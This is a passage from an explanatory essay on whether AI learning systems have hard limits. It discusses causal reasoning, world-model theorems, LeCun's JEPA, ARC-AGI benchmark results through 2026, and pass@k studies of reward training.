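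More data or computing power doesn't help, and a human statistician with only the records of the lights would face the same limit. But Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result, because assumptions can supply the missing information. If an observer knows that nothing hidden affects both lights and that Y can't affect X, the observer can work out from the records how Y responds to X.

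### From the theorem to language models

Pearl once concluded from his three levels that any system that only optimises some property of its data would stay at the level of seeing. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, quote him as writing that machine-learning systems based on statistics are "prevented from reasoning about actions, experiments and explanations".

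That follows only if the data are purely observational, but text also describes interventions, such as drug trials, failed repairs and debugging. The sentence "I switched X on by hand twenty times, and Y came on eighteen times" is enough to tell the two worlds apart, and a model that only predicts the next word can learn from it. Other sentences state causes directly, such as "smoking causes cancer". An LLM in a harness can also run its own experiments, for instance by changing one line of a program and rerunning it.

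Pearl has accepted the point about text, telling Amstat News in 2023 that the restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text", which may contain information about doing and imagining. Wu and Yu, in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, conclude that LLMs disprove his criticism of AI but not his theory of causation. They still see value in his proposal to give AI agents a separate engine for causal inference.

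He still doesn't think that larger LLMs will lead to AGI. In a February 2026 post quoted in *Scaling won't get you to AGI* (2026), he says that hospitals' raw data on treatments never reach the models. The models read what doctors wrote about the data, and the doctors already had a mental picture of how disease and treatment work. LLMs have mostly learned medicine this way, but medical students learn much of it that way too. This isn't a mathematical limit, since a hospital could give a model the raw results of a trial. It is harder to say whether a system that learns causes from other people's accounts can work out a cause that nobody has described.

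### The causal parrots argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, think cause and effect can't be learned from text. They agree that text provides a "loop hole" in the theorem, but they don't think using it amounts to understanding cause and effect.

Zečević and colleagues give the example of a correlation between how much chocolate a country eats and how many Nobel prizes its people win. A table of the two figures doesn't reveal why they go together, but articles explaining that wealth raises both do. A model trained on those articles is still only observing data, but the data now include a fact about intervening, which is that giving people chocolate won't win them prizes. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that LLMs answer causal questions correctly only because the facts were in their training data and repeating them was the best way to reduce training error.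 They admit that proving this would require tracing such facts to their sources, which is nearly impossible.

Zečević and colleagues tested several models on chains such as "A causes B, B causes C. Does A cause C?" GPT-3 was right 45% of the time and GPT-4 was always right. On questions about everyday physics, such as balls rolling off tables, the score rose from 61% for GPT-3 to 92% for GPT-4. They suspect that GPT-4 may have seen these questions in training, because an earlier version of their paper was already online.

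That suspicion doesn't easily explain GPT-4's results on another of their tests, which included chains of invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-4 answered 13 of the 15 questions correctly, and all 15 when the prompt contained a few worked examples. Because the things were invented, the model couldn't have recalled what they cause and must have applied a rule about chains. Zečević and colleagues object that a model given worked examples may just be copying the method they show, but that doesn't explain the 13 correct answers GPT-4 gave without examples.

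The evidence for parroting is stronger where the models had to recall facts. When asked about causes in six standard data sets, the models gave inconsistent answers, and GPT-3's changed considerably with the wording of the question. Microsoft's study *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* was more favourable, finding that methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat earlier algorithms. Zečević and colleagues reply that, on one popular data set, such models get only the names of two quantities and no measurements. A model given only those names must rely on memory to answer that altitude affects temperature.

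Their argument is also in tension with their own definition. They define a model as causal with respect to a question if it can give the right answer about an intervention, wherever it got the fact. By that definition, an LLM that has read how altitude affects temperature is causal with respect to that question. They are really denying that LLMs can *discover* causes, but their experiments didn't give the models a chance to try.

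### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Lampinen and colleagues did give a learner that chance. They asked whether someone could learn enough from a textbook about past experiments to become a scientist and do new ones successfully.

Their simplest test had five quantities, A to E, which affected one another in a different way each time. An expert program changed each quantity in turn to see what happened, then used the results to make a chosen quantity as large as possible. A transformer-based agent learned only by imitating recordings of the expert. In all the recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the agent act for itself in cases where D strongly affected E.

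The agent tried each quantity, noticed D's effect on E, and used it to get close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the expert's method better than they matched any of four simpler strategies, two of which relied on correlations. It can't have been reciting a fact about D and E, because D never affected E in the recordings. It had learned from them how to find out what affects what, but it still had to run experiments during the test, as the causal hierarchy theorem would suggest.

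They also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter LLM trained only to predict text. The model was given a description of a scene in which one property of the objects (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward. It wasn't told which property mattered, but it could change objects to find out. The prompt contained four worked episodes in which the answer was always one of the same two properties. Chinchilla could then identify the third property as the answer, but only if the episodes included explanations or written reasoning.

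Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their causal systems were small and had no loops, that the recordings contained an expert's experiments, and that they picked the LLM's examples for how well they worked. They expect systems that act during training to learn better strategies. Still, their results refute the claim that learning from a fixed record can never produce more than a list of known causes.

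### Where newer models fail

Later tests have required LLMs to calculate answers at all three levels. One of these, CLadder, is a set of 10,000 questions with calculated answers. According to *The Ladder*, models from 2023 and 2024 did better on its questions about seeing than on those about doing or imagining.

Aniket Vashishtha and colleagues tested newer models on short programs in *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025). Suppose a program calculates 2x + h, where h is a hidden number, and returns 10 when x is 3. To say what it would have returned if x had been 5, the model must first work out that h was 4, which gives an answer of 14. A question about doing wouldn't require inferring h from what happened. Models including o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet were 25% to 40% less accurate on questions about imagining than on questions about doing.

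The researchers then trained smaller Qwen models on such problems. Imitating a stronger model's written reasoning made them better at programs like those in training but worse at similar problems stated in words. Reinforcement learning improved performance on both. So at least part of the weakness models showed in 2025 came from how developers had trained them.

### What capable agents must have learned

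Sceptics often say that LLMs have no world model, meaning an internal representation that lets a system predict the effects of its actions. Two theorems from Google DeepMind make it possible to test this claim by looking at a system's behaviour.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that has to keep making good decisions after something changes its surroundings. The two lights show why this requires causal knowledge. Suppose someone forces X on and offers the agent a ticket that pays £1 if Y comes on. A good decision-maker would pay up to 90p if X controls Y, but only up to 50p if a hidden coin controls both. So we can tell from the highest price it will pay which world it has learned to expect. The proof varies the changes to the surroundings instead of the price, and finds the points where the agent switches decisions. For almost all environments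 of the kind the paper studies, these points are enough to reconstruct the whole causal structure relevant to the agent's success. If the agent is slightly worse than perfect, the reconstruction has small errors.

Their theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the surroundings, such as diagnoses and forecasts. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with agents whose actions do change things. The agent gets goals made up of as many as n stages in a row, and for each goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that a certain action in a certain situation leads to a certain result, then someone who can examine the agent's choices can work out an estimate of P that is wrong by at most

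√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, suppose a robot pushes a door that opens half the time. An observer can estimate that probability by offering the robot a choice between two goals that can't both be met, such as having the door open on more than 60 of 100 pushes or on 60 at most. The robot's choice shows which outcome it treats as more likely, and changing the threshold narrows down the probability. If the robot can handle goals of up to 101 stages at least half as well as any agent could, the estimate is within 10 percentage points of the truth.

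This result holds however the agent was built or trained. Richens and colleagues show that a generally capable agent's choices must contain the information an internal model would. In that sense at least, Rodney Brooks was wrong about such agents when he argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules don't change and that the agent sees everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything.

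The theorems show that a system has a world model if it does well enough at a wide range of long tasks, but they don't show that LLMs have one. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is good only at immediate goals may have learned nothing about what its actions lead to, so predicting the next word well doesn't guarantee a world model. The bound also allows large relative errors about rare events, so an agent can be very capable and still know little about the unusual situations in which self-driving cars tend to get into trouble.

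### LeCun's objection to predicting text

Pearl's argument was about what data can reveal. LeCun thinks the problem is that text is unusually easy to predict, so a method that works on text will not work on the physical world.

An LLM can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which often has around 100,000 tokens. A video model can't list a probability for every possible frame, because even a small frame of 256 by 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each, can take about 10⁴⁷³⁰⁰⁰ forms. If a network has to predict a single frame with the smallest average error, it blends the possible outcomes, so a ball that might roll left or right becomes a faint ball on each side. Much of the detail in video, such as the movement of leaves in the wind, is also impossible to predict and useless to know.

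He adds that text contains too little information. In his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, roughly fifty times as much as the text used to train a large LLM. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still making that comparison in July 2026. But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, since one frame of video is nearly identical to the next. People blind from birth also learn to reason about the physical world, although they have touch and movement to learn from, which LLMs don't.

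LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which he introduced in 2022. As Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde* explains, generative models try to reconstruct the details of a scene, while JEPA predicts an abstract summary of it. In outline, training tries to minimise

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

where x is what the system sees now, y is what it sees later and a is an action it takes in between. The encoder E turns each scene into a list of numbers, and the predictor P guesses the later list from the earlier one. E can leave out the leaves and keep the ball. It could also cheat by giving every scene the same list, which would make prediction perfect and useless, so training needs a further rule to prevent that. To plan, the system runs many possible actions through P and chooses those whose predicted result is closest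 to the goal.

E and P are neural networks that learn from data, so LeCun's proposed limit applies to one kind of model and one kind of training, not to learning in general.

He left Meta in November 2025 to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs. It raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company would start with fundamental research and that people shouldn't expect a product within months.

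In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported, LeCun called the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". But he has become more specific about what they do well. He told Wired that they were getting really good at writing code, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆* (2026) reported that he said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that LLMs excel at tasks with predictable sequences, such as coding and mathematics, but that most information in the real world is much harder to predict.

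On this view, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a month later was a success in one of the favourable cases, though its length still counts against LeCun's argument that errors accumulate. "Predictable" is an odd word for mathematics, given how long people had searched for that proof, but mathematics does consist of discrete symbols, so his distinction may still be right.

### Evidence from video and robots

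A 2025 study by Quentin Garrido, LeCun and others supports LeCun's case. They showed models pairs of videos in which one video was physically impossible, such as one where an object vanished behind a screen. A JEPA model trained on video had a larger prediction error for the impossible one 98% of the time on one standard test. Models that predicted pixels and LLMs that accepted video did not do much better than chance.

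Meta's V-JEPA 2, from the same year, was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of recordings from robots. It could then plan the movements of robot arms for simple tasks in laboratories that were not in its training data, and it successfully picked up and placed unfamiliar objects 65% to 80% of the time. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported JEPA's training target but found current models brittle.

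Video generators are evidence that a model can learn something about how space works while predicting detail that LeCun considers a waste of effort. They predict pixels or something close to them, but most start from random noise and refine it step by step, which lets them produce one sharp future instead of a blurred average of many. In September 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind gave pictures of small mazes to the generator Veo 3 and asked for videos of the solutions. Nobody had trained it specifically to solve mazes, but it produced a correct video within ten attempts for 78% of them. The previous version did so for 14%.

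LeCun's main example in Seoul was driving. A teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, he said, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. But the teenager has already spent about sixteen years learning how objects move, and driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities. The comparison shows that today's systems learn from experience much less efficiently than people do, but not which design would fix that.

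The line between LLMs and world models is also blurring. Many LLMs now take in images and video, though they still make visual errors on questions people find easy, and some robot controllers are built on LLMs. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for everything from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a system that only chooses actions can be seen as containing one. Either side might therefore cite a successful robot with an LLM inside it as evidence. Outsiders also can't yet compare LeCun's systems with the alternatives, because AMI Labs and its rivals disclose little, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

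## Whether learning systems can handle unfamiliar problems

LeCun's comparison between teenage drivers and self-driving cars is about how quickly each learns. François Chollet, the AI researcher who called LLMs with code interpreters neurosymbolic, had already made speed of learning the measure of intelligence in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that developers can increase a program's skill by giving it more data. With enough examples, they can make a program excellent at Go without making it any quicker to learn a second game. Similarly, two people might play a card game equally well, though one learned it in ten games and the other in ten million. A tournament would rank them equally, although the first is the better learner.

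Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, he rates a learner that reaches a given level of skill at

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

averaged over a range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is how much the test situations differ from the ones the learner practised on. A learner rates highly if it starts with little knowledge, sees few examples and still copes with very different situations. Chollet defined these quantities by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do certain jobs. No general method can calculate such lengths, so he also made a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1.

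Each task in the corpus is a puzzle about coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids and has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output. In a simple invented example, the first input has a blue shape of four cells and a red shape of six, and the output has only the red shape. That fits both "keep the red shape" and "keep the largest shape". The second input has a green shape of nine cells and a red shape of two, and the output has only the green shape, so the rule must be about size. The solver then gets a new input and has to draw the output grid with every cell right.

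Every ARC task has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), solvers need only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the fact that objects persist. Chollet expected LLMs to do badly because he thought they retrieved and blended patterns from their training data, and so could not work out a rule unlike any they had seen, even an easy one. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded to run the tests, still makes the same claim about LLMs that answer without reasoning first.

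### Two sets of puzzles

For five years, the results supported him. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, without an LLM. GPT-4o, a leading LLM in 2024, scored about 5%. The best entry in that year's contest scored 53.5% with the help of test-time training, which adjusts a network's parameters on the examples in each new puzzle before it answers.

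On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize published a much higher score for a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. It solved 75.7% of the tasks within the foundation's spending limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had included the public practice tasks in o3's training. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to unfamiliar tasks, though it still failed some very easy ones. He also proposed that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

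So models gained this ability through a change in training and more time to reason, after increases in size had failed to produce it. This is evidence against a limit on learning systems in general. There may still be a limit on what increasing their size alone can achieve, since the *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that the newest LLMs still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026 if they had to answer without reasoning.

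ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but its tasks often combine several rules or give a shape a symbolic meaning, and people take about 300 seconds per task instead of 30. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* states that the top models scored below 5% in May 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning team scored 24% in the 2025 contest, which limits how much computing entrants can use.

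Learning systems now score highly on that test too. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November 2026. The press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* reports that the 2026 contest winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% with open-source AI and no internet connection, and that three other teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize.

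### Games without instructions

In both sets of puzzles, the solver gets all the useful information at the start. In ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched on 25 March 2026, players have to work out for themselves what the controls do and how to win. It consists of 135 small video games, each shown on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Players can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and the later levels combine ideas from the earlier ones.

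Only moves count towards the score, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. If a typical person who finished the level took h moves and the model took a, the model earns

(h/a)²

for that level, with a small allowance for beating the person. A model that takes 100 moves where the person took 10 earns 1%, and one that takes 20 earns 25%. Squaring punishes models that try everything until something works. To save money the foundation also stops a run after five times the human number of moves, so in practice the model in the first example would run out of moves at 50 and earn nothing. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last is worth a third of the marks and the first only a fifteenth.

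The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them finished every level. Learning systems are therefore being compared with the people who succeeded, and most people would score below 100%.

The leading models all scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.50%, and xAI's Grok-4.20 got 0.10%, according to the paper's April revision. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37% at the launch, when models were compared with the second-best of the ten players, so the choice of human baseline made little difference.

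### How the models failed in May

Two months later, newer models did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recordings of the two models' games, along with the reasoning they wrote. AI tools compared each recording with a correct strategy, and a person checked the findings.

The most common failure was to identify what a control did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus identified by its fourth move that one key turned a container, and by its sixth that another key poured paint. It never inferred that it should turn the container and then pour to copy a target pattern.

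The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 misidentified a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves testing that idea. A model could win a level despite misunderstanding how the game worked. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 moves under the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, which Opus never worked out, and it scored 2.04% for the game.

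Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right theory but not use it. In a game based on reflections, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect and went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because GPT-5.5's reasoning was not visible in the official test and the foundation had to study it in a different set-up.

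These mistakes fit Chollet's account of LLMs fairly well, since the models applied patterns from their training data to games designed to resemble nothing in it. But a person who has never seen the game also starts by guessing what it resembles. The models' real weakness was failing to revise that guess when events in the game contradicted it. Whether further training could fix this was an open question.

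### From under 1% to 100%

The best score rose from 0.5% in March to 99.9% in early September and 100% by December. The scores depend heavily on the harness. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the other column gives results with the settings each company offers its own customers.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | With the company's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
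| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The July figures come from two articles in The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reported the December figures in *ARC Prize 2026*, taking them from the foundation's announcement on the 4th.

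GPT-6 Astra made the biggest advance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model turned each game into a compact set of symbols. For a game with sliding parts, one of its notes read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours and the note gives the order in which to move the parts. Other notes recorded which cell to click for each control, or the player's position and direction at a given turn. Nobody had supplied this notation. Opus 5 had already begun to write games as algebra in July, but Astra's notes were more precise and held more information.

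A note like that connects the effect of each control to a plan, which is what Opus 4.7 was missing in the paint game. In one run with OpenAI's settings, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many moves on average. The foundation had expected people to keep using fewer moves than AI even after models learned to finish the games. Instead, it found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

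Astra went further when a different harness let it write and run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a path, another to handle fights and a third to predict where the patrols would go, then checked the predictions against the screen. The people who took the test had no such tools, so the foundation credits these results to the model and its tools together.

### What the harness gap means

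Under the standard harness, a model loses its private reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes it wrote in its visible reply. OpenAI's settings preserve the private reasoning and compress the record of the game when it gets long. At the highest level of reasoning effort, these settings raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6%.

More reasoning was a poor substitute for better memory. With OpenAI's settings, which improved its memory, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, including none, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% without them. Runs with these settings also cost less at every level, because the model didn't have to work out the same things repeatedly.

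The foundation had good reasons to be strict about harnesses at first. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness contained people's ideas about how to play, and those ideas didn't carry over, so a high score of that kind mostly measures the ingenuity of whoever built the harness.

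OpenAI's settings are different because they contain nothing about the games. Chollet made the same distinction when OpenAI published the 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. He ruled out harnesses that people had made for the test, but accepted general settings available to every customer, provided the company reported the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score, though it still thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness.

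The higher scores matter more for the question of hard limits. People remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, so a model that does the same has no unfair advantage over them. If it wins, a learning system with an ordinary memory can do the task. The standard scores are better for measuring progress because they compare models under the same conditions. On those scores, the best model rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in less than nine months. Comparing March's 0.5% with December's 100% may exaggerate the improvement, since the March models might also have done better with more memory.

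Entrants in the foundation's contest have come to rely less on clever harnesses. ARC Prize reported that one team, Tufa Labs, credited an early result to better base models and image input, and found that its hand-built tools made its results worse. Tufa later won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%, according to Faisal.

### Training on similar tasks

Companies may have produced some of this skill by training models on large amounts of data, a possibility Chollet warned about in 2019. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how they could do this with the older puzzles. A model invents new puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the company trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of rounds, few puzzles of that kind would still be unfamiliar to the model.

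The foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. Its evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as plain numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colours, yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. So its training data included ARC puzzles, but this doesn't show how much they helped.

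The case is weaker for ARC-AGI-3, because the private games deliberately differ from the public ones. The designers also tested for novelty, treating two games as probably too similar if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. But nobody outside the companies knows what they trained their models on. The Decoder reported a suspicion that they had used similar games, and said that results on a private test called Witness suggested narrower gains for Opus 5.

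Some results in ARC Prize's table suggest that skill at unfamiliar grid puzzles doesn't always carry over to unfamiliar games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 81.7% and 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2, which uses grid puzzles, but 2.55% and 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses games. The table doesn't give the harness for each score, so differences in harness could explain part of the gap.

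If the companies did train on thousands of similar games, the models would still have had to win games they had never seen. Training would therefore have given them a general skill at games of this sort, and the claim that learning can't supply it would be false. It would be much less clear that the models are efficient learners in Chollet's sense, because his formula divides by all the relevant experience, while the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the moves in the game itself and not the training. The score also leaves out the cost of Astra's best run, which was $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human players about $13 per game before bonuses.

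People also bring experience to the test, and many have played video games since childhood. Nobody has a good way to compare a lifetime of seeing and playing with a training run. The 96% figure therefore shows only that Astra needs few moves to master a new game, not that it needs less experience overall than a person.

### A test that keeps being replaced

Chollet's definition of intelligence has stayed the same since 2019, but he has changed his mind about what AI can do. He used to say that LLMs could not adapt to new problems. After o3, he limited this claim to LLMs that don't reason before they answer. By the spring of 2026, he and his colleagues were arguing that reasoning models work well only where they have enough knowledge of the subject and can get exact feedback on their answers. They added that human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge in this way.

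People's reasoning, like a model's, depends on familiar content, though perhaps less so. In a card puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people have to decide which cards to turn over to check a rule. Most fail when the rule is about letters and numbers, but do well when a rule with the same logic is about who may drink beer.

He also expected ARC-AGI-3 to last longer than it did. In February 2026 he predicted it would last about a year, or less if companies aimed at it directly, according to posts quoted in a forum thread that intenex started. After Astra's result, he wrote that progress had been about twice as fast as he had expected.

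Each ARC-AGI test has stayed difficult for less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 less than 15 months after the test's launch, and Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 in a little over five months. For each new version, the foundation looked for tasks that people could do and the latest models could not. Models therefore score low at first by design, and those scores are poor evidence about later models. Critics who took the March 2026 results as a sign of a permanent barrier were proved wrong within six months.

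A failure would be stronger evidence of a hard limit if it lasted through several generations of models and many attempts to overcome it. The closest example in the ARC series is the poor performance of LLMs that answer without reasoning, which improved little despite years of growth in data and model size. But this limit applies to only one method, and developers got around it by adding another.

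The successes are stronger evidence, but only about the kind of task in the test. The foundation points out that ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and a definite way to win. Many real-life problems have neither. GPT-6.2 Astra can work out the aim of a game that nobody has explained, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it has extreme difficulty telling what its users want. If he is right, its skill at finding a game's goal has not carried over to conversation.

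ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to launch in early 2027, is meant to test invention. According to Faisal, the organisers accept that AI can now work through open problems, including famous ones in mathematics, once somebody has stated them formally. They want tasks that require a new idea rather than a known one. Such tasks will be harder to design than the games, because designers can specify a puzzle's answer or a game's winning position in advance, but not the new idea they hope to see.

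## Whether training can produce reasoning that was not in the data

ARC Prize wants its next test to require new ideas. Many sceptics think no learning system could pass such a test legitimately, because they believe a model only recombines what was in its training data. That claim is hard to check without a standard for how much recombining counts as new, since every new proof is also built from familiar symbols and rules.

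In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a narrower, experimentally testable claim about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards ("reward training"), in which an automatic check rewards correct answers. They argue that reward training, as developers now practise it, makes a model find solutions more often that it could already find, but doesn't enable it to find new ones.

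### Pass@k

Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on one try, its chance of solving it within k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 is a rough estimate of everything the model can solve with some luck.

Suppose a base model (the model before reward training) has a 2% chance of solving each problem. After training, its chance rises to 60% on nine tenths of the problems and falls to zero on the rest.

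| Tries per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 8 | 15% | 90% |
| 64 | 73% | 90% |
| 114 | 90% | 90% |
| 256 | 99% | 90% |

The trained model is far better when each model gets one try per problem. But the base model does equally well with 114 tries and better with more, because it occasionally solves problems that the trained model never solves.

Yue and colleagues found curves of this shape in almost all their tests. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with reward-trained versions on six sets of mathematics problems, and ran similar tests on programming and on questions about pictures. On the Minerva set, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems in 128 tries than its trained version. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six training algorithms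 gave much the same result.

A model can guess a right answer if it has enough tries, so the researchers read the reasoning on the hardest school problems that the models solved. On 24 of the 25 problems, the base model had reasoned soundly at least once. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems.

Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of tries. So the base model could improve, but the new material came from the stronger model.

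The claim is meaningful only if k is limited, because an LLM gives almost any text some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues admit that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. They also limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that longer training or better exploration might do more.

### Why the curves cross

A training program typically samples about eight attempts at each problem and compares their rewards. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 92% of groups. In the most common algorithm, an attempt's influence depends on how far its reward is above or below the group's average, so the model learns nothing from eight failures. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same parameters and makes the model rely more on the approaches it already uses most. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*,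 argues that the model may lose rare solutions this way before the training program ever samples them.

Zhou points out that training on every possible attempt, weighted by its probability, would make any correct solution more likely. The loss therefore comes from taking too few samples, not from rewards themselves. In his experiments, both pass@1 and performance over many tries improved when training kept the model close to its original behaviour on problems where the base model had failed all eight attempts.

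Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, add that most training is wasted for widening the range of problems a model can solve. A model that succeeds on one attempt in eight is practically certain to succeed within 256 attempts, so more practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can narrow the model's approaches. When they extended training from 5 passes through the data to 20, pass@1 on two harder sets of problems rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, and pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

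Ordinary reward training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, but it made a larger number unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. The newly solvable problems are the most direct evidence against the claim that reward training adds nothing. They aren't conclusive, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

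The next experiment trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. This form of reward training penalises every failure, so the model learned only what to avoid, yet its pass@256 still rose above the base model's on the harder sets. A refined method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30, while the most common algorithm lowered it to 46.7%. On three larger sets, the refined method equalled the base model or beat it by less than half a percentage point. Reward training therefore doesn't have to reduce the range of problems a model can solve, but these experiments don't show it expanding that range very far.

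Adding a little teaching to reward training helps more than reward training alone. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a teacher's reasoning on 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what they could solve, then applied reward training, and repeated this three times. On average across five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points above the base models' score, whereas ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points.

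Bangera and Gupta (2026) still defend the sceptical view in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*. They followed a model with a billion parameters through 13 stages of reward training on school arithmetic. They planted mistakes in its reasoning and tested how well a simple classifier could detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifier did about equally well at every stage, so they concluded that training doesn't change the model's thinking. But a model could learn a new way to solve problems without representing planted errors any differently. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, which they take as proof that the knowledge was already there. A rise would more naturally suggest that the model had learned something new, although it amounts to only three of the 128 problems they tested.

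### New skills from old ones

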